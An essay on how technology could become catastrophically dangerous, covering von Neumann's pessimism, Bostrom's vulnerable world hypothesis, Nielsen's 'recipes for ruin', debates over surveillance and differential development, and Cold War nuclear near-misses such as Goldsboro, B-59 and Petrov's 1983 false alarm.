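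The only defence against some dangerous technologies may be not to develop them. Nielsen imagines a cheap and easy recipe for making a large black hole on the surface of the Earth. The only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. He considers this example logically possible but implausible. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which covers less exotic cases, is that some level of technology makes civilization's devastation almost certain unless governance changes greatly. Deutsch could reply that knowing what not to build, and how to get everyone to agree not to build it, is knowledge too. That would save his principle, but he would then have to accept that restraint is sometimes the solution and could not dismiss it as blind pessimism.

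### No cure for progress

John von Neumann doubted that anyone could suppress the harmful parts of science and keep the rest. In 1955 Fortune magazine asked prominent Americans to imagine the next 25 years for a series called "The Fabulous Future". According to The Free Press, most of the contributions were cheerful, and von Neumann's was the exception.

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann (1955) argued that the danger came from the fixed size of the Earth. Faster machines and communications had mostly let people operate over larger areas, because human habits and reaction times still determined how long things took. From the mid-eighteenth century until the early twentieth, there was always room to expand, and expansion absorbed the tensions that technology created. By 1955 that room was running out. He thought that by 1940 even the larger countries of Western Europe were too small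 to survive a major military defeat, and that better aircraft and nuclear weapons had since made every country too small. By then a minor invention could decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure, so even if one was possible, as Deutsch could still say, it would come too late.

Von Neumann's most detailed example is control of the climate. Spreading a microscopic layer of coloured material over ice would make the ice absorb more sunlight and melt, changing the local climate. He estimated this would cost about as much as building a railway system. But anyone who understood the atmosphere well enough to improve the weather in one region would also know how to ruin it in another. He concluded that technologies become more destabilizing as they become more useful, so the danger comes from technological power itself rather than from a few perverse inventions.

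He therefore considered it a mistake to try to ban particular technologies, in a passage that Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints. The sciences are so intertwined that in the long run a ban would work only if it ended all technological progress. Governments can keep secret military research separate from open research for perhaps five years, but a ban on a dangerous technology would have to last. Whoever broke the ban would also gain a military advantage, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide. An authority able to do that could exist only if nations had already resolved the conflicts that made the ban necessary. He thought people would accept such a ban only after the disasters they feared had happened.

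This is a strong argument against permanently suppressing a branch of knowledge, but a weaker one against banning a product. Governments phased out CFCs without suppressing chemistry, which was easier because manufacturers could find substitutes and CFCs gave no military advantage. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not done so, although the basic physics is public. A temporary delay can also help if people use the time to build defences. Von Neumann himself accepted that a gain of a few years may be important in military secrecy.

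Von Neumann thought it would be better to eliminate war as a means of national policy, but he was cautious about how long the desire to do so would last, which left day-to-day judgement. In the passage that Nielsen quotes, he writes that "for progress there is no cure", and that people can specify in advance only the qualities they will need: patience, flexibility and intelligence. He argues that nobody can predict how technology will transform society, and that most first guesses are wrong. Some of his own guesses support this. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, and that people would probably be intervening in the climate on a scale difficult to imagine. He did better when he remarked that carbon dioxide from coal and oil may already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit.

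Day-to-day judgement works best when each decision is small enough to reverse before too much depends on it, so it is less useful against a weapon that works the first time someone uses it. Von Neumann also took some hope from the past, writing that humanity has faced "similar tests" and seems to have a congenital ability to come through. This fits badly with his earlier argument that the new crisis was different because technology had outgrown the Earth.

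### Believing that people can succeed

If survival depends on many decisions that people have not yet made, their attitude may affect the outcome. Danaher bases his modest techno-optimism on this idea. He makes four claims:

1. It is reasonable to believe that technology could play a key role in making good prevail over bad.
2. Whether this happens depends to a meaningful extent on what people do together.
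3. Believing that they can succeed makes them more likely to act in ways that bring success.
4. People should therefore cultivate this belief and act on it.

Danaher supports the third claim with psychological research in which people with positive beliefs about their goals, and about their ability to influence them, tended to do better than people with gloomier or supposedly more realistic beliefs. The cases include romantic relationships and patients with HIV or breast cancer. Hopeful patients may suffer less stress and take better care of their health. This also answers Alexander Wilson's charge of superstition, because the belief affects what happens by changing how people behave.

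These findings are limited evidence about humanity's survival. Patients with milder illness may find it easier to be hopeful, so a link between hope and recovery does not prove that hope caused it. Patients can also do a good deal about their own health, whereas one person can do very little about the risk of nuclear war. Danaher recognizes that optimism has to become collective, and wants people to build institutions that choose good goals and develop technology to meet them. But the studies he cites do not test whether an optimistic society builds better institutions.

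He takes a condition from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who developed the theory for individuals. The belief people cultivate has to help them make realistic plans, not tell them that everything will be fine and they can sit back. Even then, it improves their chances only marginally. A patient who believes she will recover if she takes her medicine every day knows what to do, while one who simply believes she will recover may skip it.

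How much reason people have to make an effort depends on how much it would raise the chance of a good outcome. Someone who thinks the chance is 99% whether or not people try has no reason to try, and neither does someone who thinks it is 1% either way. A pessimist who thinks effort would raise the chance from 5% to 15% has ten times as much reason to work as an optimist who thinks it would raise the chance from 98% to 99%, if they agree about what is at stake and what the effort would require.

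Optimism can fulfil itself only as far as effort can improve the odds. Suppose people's best effort can raise the chance of a good outcome from 5% to 15%. If they become convinced that the chance is 95%, and this inspires them to do everything they can, the belief has helped them but is still false. It may also lead them to take risks that make sense only at 95%, and experiments have found that people who escape one disaster sometimes prepare less for the next. Believing that effort can raise the chance from 5% to 15% gives them a reason to work without misleading them. Confidence can change only what people do, and the lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo bomb reacted even though its designers believed it would be inert.

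Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in saying that people have a duty to be optimistic. This duty is easier to defend if it means looking for solutions rather than expecting them.

Optimism about other people can be self-fulfilling. Suppose several countries would each give up a dangerous weapon if they expected the others to do the same, and keep it otherwise. Then whichever outcome they all expect, cooperation or betrayal, will happen. In this case inspectors and public commitments can create the confidence that makes an agreement work. But in the situation von Neumann feared, a country would gain by keeping its weapon even if all the others gave theirs up. Trust alone would not persuade that country to disarm, so the agreement would need a way to penalize cheating.

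## How technology could become more dangerous than defences can handle

Inspectors and penalties can hold an agreement together when only a few governments are able to build a weapon, but they would be of little use if millions of people could build one at home. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, since nobody can un-invent anything. So far they have drawn many balls, mostly white and none black. Bostrom writes that "we have just been lucky" and does not credit careful policy.

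Bostrom's main illustration is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If a hundred people had known it, and each had a 3% chance of giving it away, there would have been a 95% chance that at least one did. Governments would then have had to confiscate glass and batteries. Bostrom describes two outcomes: either law and order collapse or, in the better case, people abandon the cities, live without electricity and face execution for owning the wrong materials.

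Nuclear bombs are expensive because fissile material is hard to produce, not because of the energy they release. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity. The difficulty of producing fissile material was a matter of luck, not something anyone in 1933 had arranged.

### The hypothesis

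The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In its more exact form, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they move far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world like the present one, with three features:

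1. Limited preventive policing. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
2. Limited global governance. No mechanism reliably solves problems of cooperation between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motives. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

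He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Of the eight billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion. He deliberately sets the bar much lower than existential catastrophe because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes in government, and people who hate surveillance might still accept it to prevent a disaster of this size. The lower bar also makes the hypothesis easier to believe, since someone can accept it without believing that technology will probably end humanity.

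Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He only thinks it unreasonable, on present evidence, to be confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, an example of what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction becomes too easy for civilization to withstand. That threshold depends on how much damage one attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could use that year to make a biological agent able to kill billions, one successful group would be enough to devastate civilization. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy a city whatever the consequences for themselves.

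If technology made a "safe first strike" possible (Type-2a), even leaders who aren't fanatics might start a war. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, which gave each less reason to attack first. Strategists attributed this partly to missile submarines, which they believed no attacker could wipe out in a first strike. They may have been wrong, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that for a period the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. If technology had made it easy for both sides to track submarines and hard to detect missile launches, whichever side struck first would have come through fairly well and the other would have lost everything. Two governments that both wanted peace could then have gone to war because each feared the other was about to attack.

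In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario (Type-2b), the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so the emissions expected to cause about 3°C of warming would cause 15°C or 20°C. Nobody could cause devastation alone, since each driver and factory owner would add almost nothing to the warming, but each would still save money by continuing to emit.

The last kind (Type-0) is an accident. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment turns ordinary matter into a hypothetical form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, although their analysis could contain a hidden flaw, as the yield calculation for Castle Bravo did. Bostrom reserves this category for cases where even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead. If the wartime physicists had found a 1% chance that a bomb would ignite the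 atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be certain, their leaders might have tested it anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. Any resulting disaster would have been due as much to rivalry as to bad luck, and more caution on one side would not have removed the rivalry.

### What could make a vulnerable world safe

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, very effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He expects only limited help from the first two. Invention in general would end only if nearly everyone in the world stopped, and he would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself.

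Changing people's motives helps less than it seems to. Nobody knows whether devastating civilization with some future weapon would take one attacker or a thousand. Cutting the number of willing attackers from 1,000 to 500 prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the two. Because the uncertainty covers several powers of ten, Bostrom thinks that halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Greater altruism has the same limitation. Suppose half the world would do something slightly harmful to save 1% of their income. If they became twice as altruistic and would do it only to save 2%, this would avert disaster only if the actual saving lay between 1% and 2%.

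That leaves policing and governance. To illustrate extreme policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones send a continuous feed to AI systems, which pass anything suspicious to human officers. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. A state could also build such a system and keep it mostly switched off until a danger appeared.

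Surveillance at home does not stop governments from attacking each other, and may make them better at it, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their citizens. Preventing a first strike that is safe for the attacker would take an authority able to enforce an agreement between great powers. Some dangers would require both surveillance and such an authority. If a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, one country that refused to monitor its laboratories would endanger all the others.

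Bostrom uses the Cold War to argue that people may not respond adequately even after a black ball comes into view. Both sides accepted that nuclear war could happen at any time, and they spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. If a dangerous discovery were easy to copy, people might misuse it within days of publication.

Bostrom says he has not weighed the overall case for stronger policing and global governance, though people often read his paper as a proposal for a world police state. He claims that the hypothesis gives people one reason to strengthen both, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Since he gives no probability, readers can't yet use the argument to decide how much liberty to give up. For the near term he suggests milder steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories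 and better tracking of key equipment.

### How vulnerable, and why

Nielsen thinks it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but not human extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, though this took a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he says, bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost.

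He explains the trend by generalizing von Neumann's point about the weather. Someone who learns to control a system well enough to improve it can very often use the same control to make it worse. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but it also underpinned nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons. A deep enough understanding of reality is therefore "intrinsically dual use". He says logic alone can't determine whether such understanding does more good than harm in the long run, because that depends on how this universe happens to be built.

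Nielsen most fears a "recipe for ruin", a simple, inexpensive recipe that a small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He asks readers to imagine a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry. If it holds up, a civilization could have the materials for a recipe for ruin around it for its whole history and be safe only because nobody had discovered the recipe.

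This is a good answer to people who think the idea absurd, but it gives no reason to think that Earth is such a planet. Nielsen believes that people will probably discover recipes for ruin if science continues under present institutions. He admits that he can't fully argue for this, and attributes the disagreement partly to training. Physicists and chemists have often seen simple rules produce shocking results, he says, while economists have had little reason to develop a feeling for it. That may explain who worries without showing who is right. Economists could reply that they have seen people adapt to one predicted disaster after another. No one can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all the technologies people might ever invent.

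His emphasis on degrees is useful in practice because people can change how dangerous something is. A germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and brick walls. The exception is what Nielsen calls a "dominant" recipe, one that no defence could stop, like his recipe for a black hole. He also argues that there are so many possible technologies that people will never invent most of them, so it matters which ones their institutions lead them to look for.

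### The safety that markets leave out

If vulnerability depends on institutions, we need to know which ones produce safety. Companies provide much of it without being asked. After several de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, broke up in mid-air in the early 1950s, the company strengthened the cabin against metal fatigue. By Nielsen's figures, airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fifty-fold in fifty years. He attributes this to incentives, since passengers can see a crash and choose another airline, and the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing billions.

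This slightly overstates the market's role, because governments also certify aircraft and investigate accidents. And customers don't always want more safety. The deputy head of safety at a major airline told Nielsen that he would turn the seats to face backwards, which is very slightly safer, but that passengers hate it.

Markets are much worse at preventing harm that takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or that falls on other people. A factory that saves money by polluting a river harms its neighbours, and a householder who skimps on wiring puts the whole street at risk. Societies have dealt with fire through widespread changes, including to building materials, alarms and the law. This protection is very expensive, even though everyone understands the danger. Nielsen says that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, but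 the study he cites estimates the total cost of fire, which may include damage as well as prevention, so spending on safety alone could be lower.

A company may have good reason to take a catastrophic risk, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion can earn $10 million from a project that has a one in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, ten times the gain, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million, so it has good reason to go ahead. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't correct this incentive, because the company couldn't pay the full damages. Economists' standard remedy is to charge a tax beforehand equal to the expected harm, and Nielsen suggests considering one for AI. Such a tax would be hard to set, because someone would have to estimate the probability of disaster.

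He uses the same distinction to explain why much of the safety work at AI companies does not reassure him. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay in 2016, users soon taught it racial slurs, and the embarrassment encouraged other companies to train their systems to behave. The market rewards that work, but he expects it to do far less about dangerous knowledge that highly capable AI might help people find, since the harm would fall on everyone and be hard to trace to one firm. He compares training a single system to refuse to trying to make matches safe while leaving the city flammable, because others will build systems without the safeguards. Safeguards on the most capable systems could still give society time to strengthen its defences, if systems without them lag behind.

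### Is the urn a fair picture?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that luck is notoriously difficult to prove. Bostrom's remark is defensible if it means only that nobody's good conduct made bombs hard to build. Szilard could not have known in 1933 how the physics would turn out. But this one case doesn't show how likely the bad result was or how many black balls remain. "Lucky" suggests that people faced long odds, which the paper does not establish.

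Ćirković's larger complaint is that the urn metaphor makes invention look random. If invention isn't random, people should study the possible technologies before developing more of them. He proposes a map showing which technologies depend on which others, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. He compares this to diagnosing a car that won't start. The owner despairs at the tens of thousands of parts, while a mechanic needs only a rough idea of what the main groups of parts do and which ones tend to fail.

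Bostrom had already conceded part of this. He suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, and tying some together with elastic so that one invention brings others with it. Ćirković is right that Bostrom's paper does little with these amendments, and a partial map would improve any policy on technology. But nobody has the experience of black balls that the mechanic has of broken cars, because nobody has seen one. Ćirković answers doubts about feasibility by citing confident predictions that failed, such as Auguste Comte's claim that people would never learn what stars are made of. He says that sceptics bear the burden of proof, but it seems fairer to put it on whoever wants to rely on the map. A good map would also be dangerous to publish, because it would show attackers where to look.

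### Wealth and freedom as protection

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends political liberty and fast technological progress. Its central idea is that vaccines and better protective equipment might do the job that Bostrom gives to the police. It argues that dangerous inventions have antidotes, that wealth makes safety affordable, and that free societies produce more of both. The fire bill supports the point about wealth, since a poor country could not pay it.

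The essay also argues from probability. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote has a 50% chance of coming first. If they draw ten at a time, and are safe whenever both come out in the same handful, their chance of being safe rises to about 55%. With handfuls of fifty, it is about 75%. The danger therefore falls when more people invent more things at once, and faster drawing also shortens the wait for an antidote that comes after the black ball.

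The calculation is correct but depends on two generous assumptions. One is that every black ball has an antidote. The essay infers this from the power of technology and from a guess that there is at most one black ball for every 500 million white ones. But millions of harmless inventions might include none that stops a particular weapon. The other assumption is that an antidote protects people as soon as it is invented. But a vaccine has to be manufactured and delivered to billions of people, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once. Defences also often depend on whole societies coordinating, as Nielsen observes, and faster invention doesn't make institutions coordinate any faster.

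*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* is more persuasive about the errors of central control. If a government suppresses the wrong technology, it may stay wrong for a long time and block the people who could have corrected it. In a free society many people make different bets, and some will be right. This is a strong argument for freedom with most technologies, but easy nukes turn it into an argument against freedom, because when many people decide independently, somebody will do the reckless thing, and the others' good sense won't undo it.

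### When the remedy becomes the danger

The same essay argues that a global surveillance state would itself be an existential risk. It notes that states have come closer than anyone else to causing devastation on the scale Bostrom describes. It estimates that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and that the Khmer Rouge executed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A world government would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have a motive to crush dissent, and no outside rival could stop it.

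Bostrom himself warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. He thinks technical safeguards could help, such as requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can see the surveillance data. He also thinks a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He may be right on both points, but surveillance could still create more existential risk than it removes. Suppose it cut the chance of an existential catastrophe from 10% to 2%, but carried a 10% chance of permanent worldwide tyranny. Such a tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe, so on those numbers people would be worse off with the system.

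Ćirković suspects that surveillance would also create the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. He argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the apocalyptic residual, so oppressive policing could lead to more attackers, and then to harsher policing. A novel is weak evidence, and the doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to acquire weapons of mass destruction in the 1990s, formed in democratic Japan. Still, the loop is plausible enough that anyone planning mass surveillance ought to check for it.

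Nielsen looks for surveillance that could detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people's liberties. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning very strong safeguards rather than a literal mathematical proof. Some of the parts exist in early form. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so a screening service could check an order for synthetic DNA without learning what the customer is making. In nuclear inspections, related methods might let a country prove that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. When asked in 2026 whether a complete system is possible, Nielsen answered, "Not with current understanding."

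### Changing the order of inventions

A less drastic approach is to influence which inventions come first. Under Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. This can work even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because a defence is much more useful if it arrives before the weapon. Bostrom would discourage laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs, and would promote disease monitoring and air filtration.

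Scientists often say that if they don't make a discovery, someone else will. Bostrom replies that a scientist who made no difference to the timing would be wasting effort. But if the work brings a dangerous discovery forward by a month, the world spends an extra month without a defence against it.

The principle assumes that people can guess a ball's colour better than chance before they draw it. A regulator who can't will delay as many antidotes as weapons. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that bans can also leave a technology to the wrong people. If the United States banned laser isotope separation, companies such as GE and Hitachi would stop using it for nuclear power, but North Korea would carry on.

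Von Neumann thought the sorting was impossible. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he wrote that people can never "separate the lions from the lambs". Like his argument against bans, this is truer of basic science than of finished products such as air filters, which are very hard to use as weapons.

Military technology shows why the label "defensive" can mislead. A good missile shield could let a country attack first with less fear of retaliation, even though it sounds purely defensive. Missile submarines carry some of the most destructive weapons ever built, yet strategists credit them with making a first strike less tempting. Classifying either one correctly requires knowing what the other side has and how it will react.

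Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a manifesto in 2023 for what he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Nielsen finds considerable overlap with Bostrom's principle, and says Buterin puts more emphasis on bringing the market into line with it. D/acc focuses on building protection faster, which free societies will accept more readily than bans. However, it depends more on people being able to recognize which technologies are defensive. A funder of laboratory research can be cautious about a doubtful case, but once the label "defensive" attracts money, every company has a reason to apply it to its own product.

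Nielsen thinks neither man has solved the problem of who pays. Much protection benefits everyone whether or not they contributed, so markets supply too little of it, and he doesn't want humanity's safety to depend on altruism alone. He supports attempts, including some by Buterin, to design new ways of paying for this protection. In his 2026 talk, Nielsen said that people were nowhere near a convincing programme for supplying enough safety. He wants them to develop ideas that look unrealistic now, so that the ideas are ready if a major disaster quickly changes what is realistic.

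## The near-misses, and how close they came

Bostrom writes that humanity has "just been lucky" with its inventions, and his main example is the atomic bomb. Nuclear weapons are a good test of this claim because they have existed since 1945 and governments have released many records of things going wrong with them. A near-miss is an event that could have led to catastrophe but did not. An alarm that would have started a war if one officer had believed it counts as a near-miss, and on a loose reading, so does an alarm that six more people would have had to believe. To judge how close an event came to catastrophe, we need to know what failed, what stopped it, and what else would still have had to go wrong.

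### Goldsboro, 1961

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber with a fuel leak broke apart near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died. The plane was carrying two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

Several safety devices on these bombs relied on the fact that a bomb normally leaves an aircraft only when the crew drops it. The break-up pulled out the same rods that a deliberate release would have, so one bomb went through most of its arming sequence on the way down. Its parachute opened, and it came to rest tangled in a tree. It did not explode, because a low-voltage switch that the crew controlled from inside the plane was still set to "safe". The other bomb hit the ground at high speed and sank into almost 20 feet of mud. Recovery workers found its switch pointing to "arm", but engineers later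 concluded that the impact had moved the indicator without completing the circuit.

People still disagree about how much protection the switch on the first bomb gave. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told Pentagon officials in 1963 that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, wrote in 1969 that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have armed the bomb. His memo became public only in 2013. Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, goes further, writing that the bombs "probably should have detonated". That seems too strong, since the switch was meant to prevent an explosion when set to safe, and it did. Jones's worry is easier to defend, because the crash had defeated the other protections and left only a simple switch.

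Goldsboro came very close to a nuclear explosion but was still fairly far from a nuclear war, which *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) defines as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons. An explosion would have been a terrible accident, but to start a war, American leaders would have had to mistake it for a Soviet attack and order retaliation, even though the Air Force would soon have known that it had lost a bomber in the same place.

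### The submarine B-59, 1962

On 27 October 1962, American ships were blockading Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles from the island. The US Navy found a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to force it to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and could not tell whether a war had begun. According to The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible*, they were working in temperatures of at least 50°C with high levels of carbon dioxide, and met searchlights and warning shots when they surfaced.

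The famous version of what happened next comes from a 2002 book by the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi. In it, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to ready the torpedo, and another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit a launch. Baum and colleagues contrast this with a 2007 account by the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, in which Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but the captain never wanted to fire and the submarine was never close to launching.

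Baum and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a person or state has some inclination to use nuclear weapons, which rises with tension and bad information, and uses them only if that inclination crosses a threshold. In Mozgovoi's version, Savitsky crossed his threshold but Arkhipov did not, so the submarine did not fire. In Savranskaya's version, neither man did. In an interview, *Schelling, la dissuasion et la chance* (Pelopidas, Frozel Barros and Motta, 2019), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas mentions witnesses who said that the crew had put a torpedo in its launch tube, though he accepts that the accounts conflict. Their testimony doesn't settle which version is right, because a captain can load a torpedo without having decided to fire it. Much of the evidence comes from what sailors remembered decades later.

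If Savitsky had fired, fewer barriers would have remained than in a false alarm. Waiting a few minutes tends to expose a false alarm, but here a nuclear weapon would have destroyed American ships, and Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond. He put the chance of war in the crisis at "between one in three and even". Stigler (2016) quotes this estimate in *The Danger of False Peril* but questions whether the threat was so serious. There is some evidence for his doubt, since Kennedy did not retaliate when Soviet forces shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba the same day, killing the pilot. We don't know whether he would have shown the same restraint after a nuclear attack on his navy.

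### The NORAD false alarm, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a large Soviet nuclear strike. As Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) explains, someone had inadvertently fed data from a test scenario into the warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the plane from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Within about six minutes officers had checked the warning against radar and satellite readings, which showed no attack, and they stood the forces down.

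The check worked because the sensors didn't share the computers' error. Suppose three people must each believe a false warning before a war can start, and each has a one in ten chance of believing it. If they judge independently, the chance that all three believe it is one in a thousand. If they are all looking at the same false screen, each is much more likely to believe it when the others do, and the chance could approach one in ten. Several checks between an alarm and a war may therefore give little more protection than one if they all depend on the same faulty source.

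For the 1979 alarm to start a war, senior officers would have had to declare the attack genuine even though radar had detected nothing, and President Jimmy Carter would have had to order a launch. It is unclear how close the news came to reaching him. In a well-known story, a caller told his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about to ring Carter when he got another call saying the alarm was false. Writers often date the story to November 1979, but it may belong to a different false alarm, in June 1980, when a computer chip failed.

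### Petrov's false alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very poor, and the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

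Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Some experts now argue that he simply followed protocol, as a well-trained officer should. Pelopidas answers that this is only half true. A Soviet leader would have had about eight minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and Petrov used up some of them deciding what to do. He was a highly qualified engineer, but the army had not trained him to question Soviet technology. His superiors later punished him for failing to keep his log properly.

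Petrov said that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night", and he was there only because a colleague could not come. Weiner thinks another officer would probably have phoned his commander and so started a nuclear war. Another officer might well have made the call, but his commanders would still have had to accept the report and pass it up to the country's leader, Yuri Andropov. Andropov would then have had to order a nuclear attack because of five missiles that ground radars could not see. Pelopidas accepts that historians don't know what the Soviet leaders would have done, and wants more research on it, but he argues that Petrov's decision kept them from facing the choice.

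### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews, who saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, and he activated the nuclear briefcase, which a Russian president can use to consult commanders and authorize a launch. According to the Nuclear Museum, no Russian leader is known to have activated it at any other time. After a few minutes, the crews could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

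The accounts Russia Matters has collected range from alarming to calm. One American expert wrote in 2013 that "a global nuclear war almost started by mistake." Pavel Podvig, a leading authority on Russia's nuclear forces, thinks people have seriously exaggerated the danger. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that the Russians had gone on "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert", which is closer to Podvig's view.

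Activating the briefcase lets the president consult and decide. To launch, Yeltsin would still have had to order an attack, commanders to transmit the order, and crews to carry it out. They would all have been reacting to a single rocket at a time of unusually good relations with the West. A later Chatham House study examines this incident together with Petrov's, partly to compare how the political climate affects such decisions. Yeltsin had good reason to doubt that the Americans were attacking, and more reason than a Soviet leader had in September 1983.

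### Three surveys

These five cases are a small selection. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, examines 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002. Five of the 13 arose from escalating conflicts, including two confrontations between India and Pakistan. Others arose from a military exercise that Soviet leaders misread, a false warning from a spy and the failed Soviet coup of 1991. The report excludes weapons accidents such as Goldsboro. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals "saved the day" on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol.

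Baum and colleagues compiled a longer list of 60 incidents. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in 59 of them, and the exception is the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far. They also worked out 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin, in two main groups. In one, a state knowingly strikes first, perhaps after a crisis or conventional war has escalated. In the other, it strikes first while believing that it is retaliating, because it has misread an accident, an exercise or a faulty sensor. B-59 fits the first group, and the other four cases fit the second. Goldsboro is in the second because leaders might have mistaken an accidental explosion for an attack.

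They decline to say how close any of the incidents came to war, calling this "a matter of subtle historical interpretation" on which experts disagree. They think any probability they gave now would involve a lot of guesswork. This is reasonable, but it also means that the length of their list is little guide to the danger, since all 59 incidents could have been narrow escapes, or none of them may ever have been likely to lead to war.

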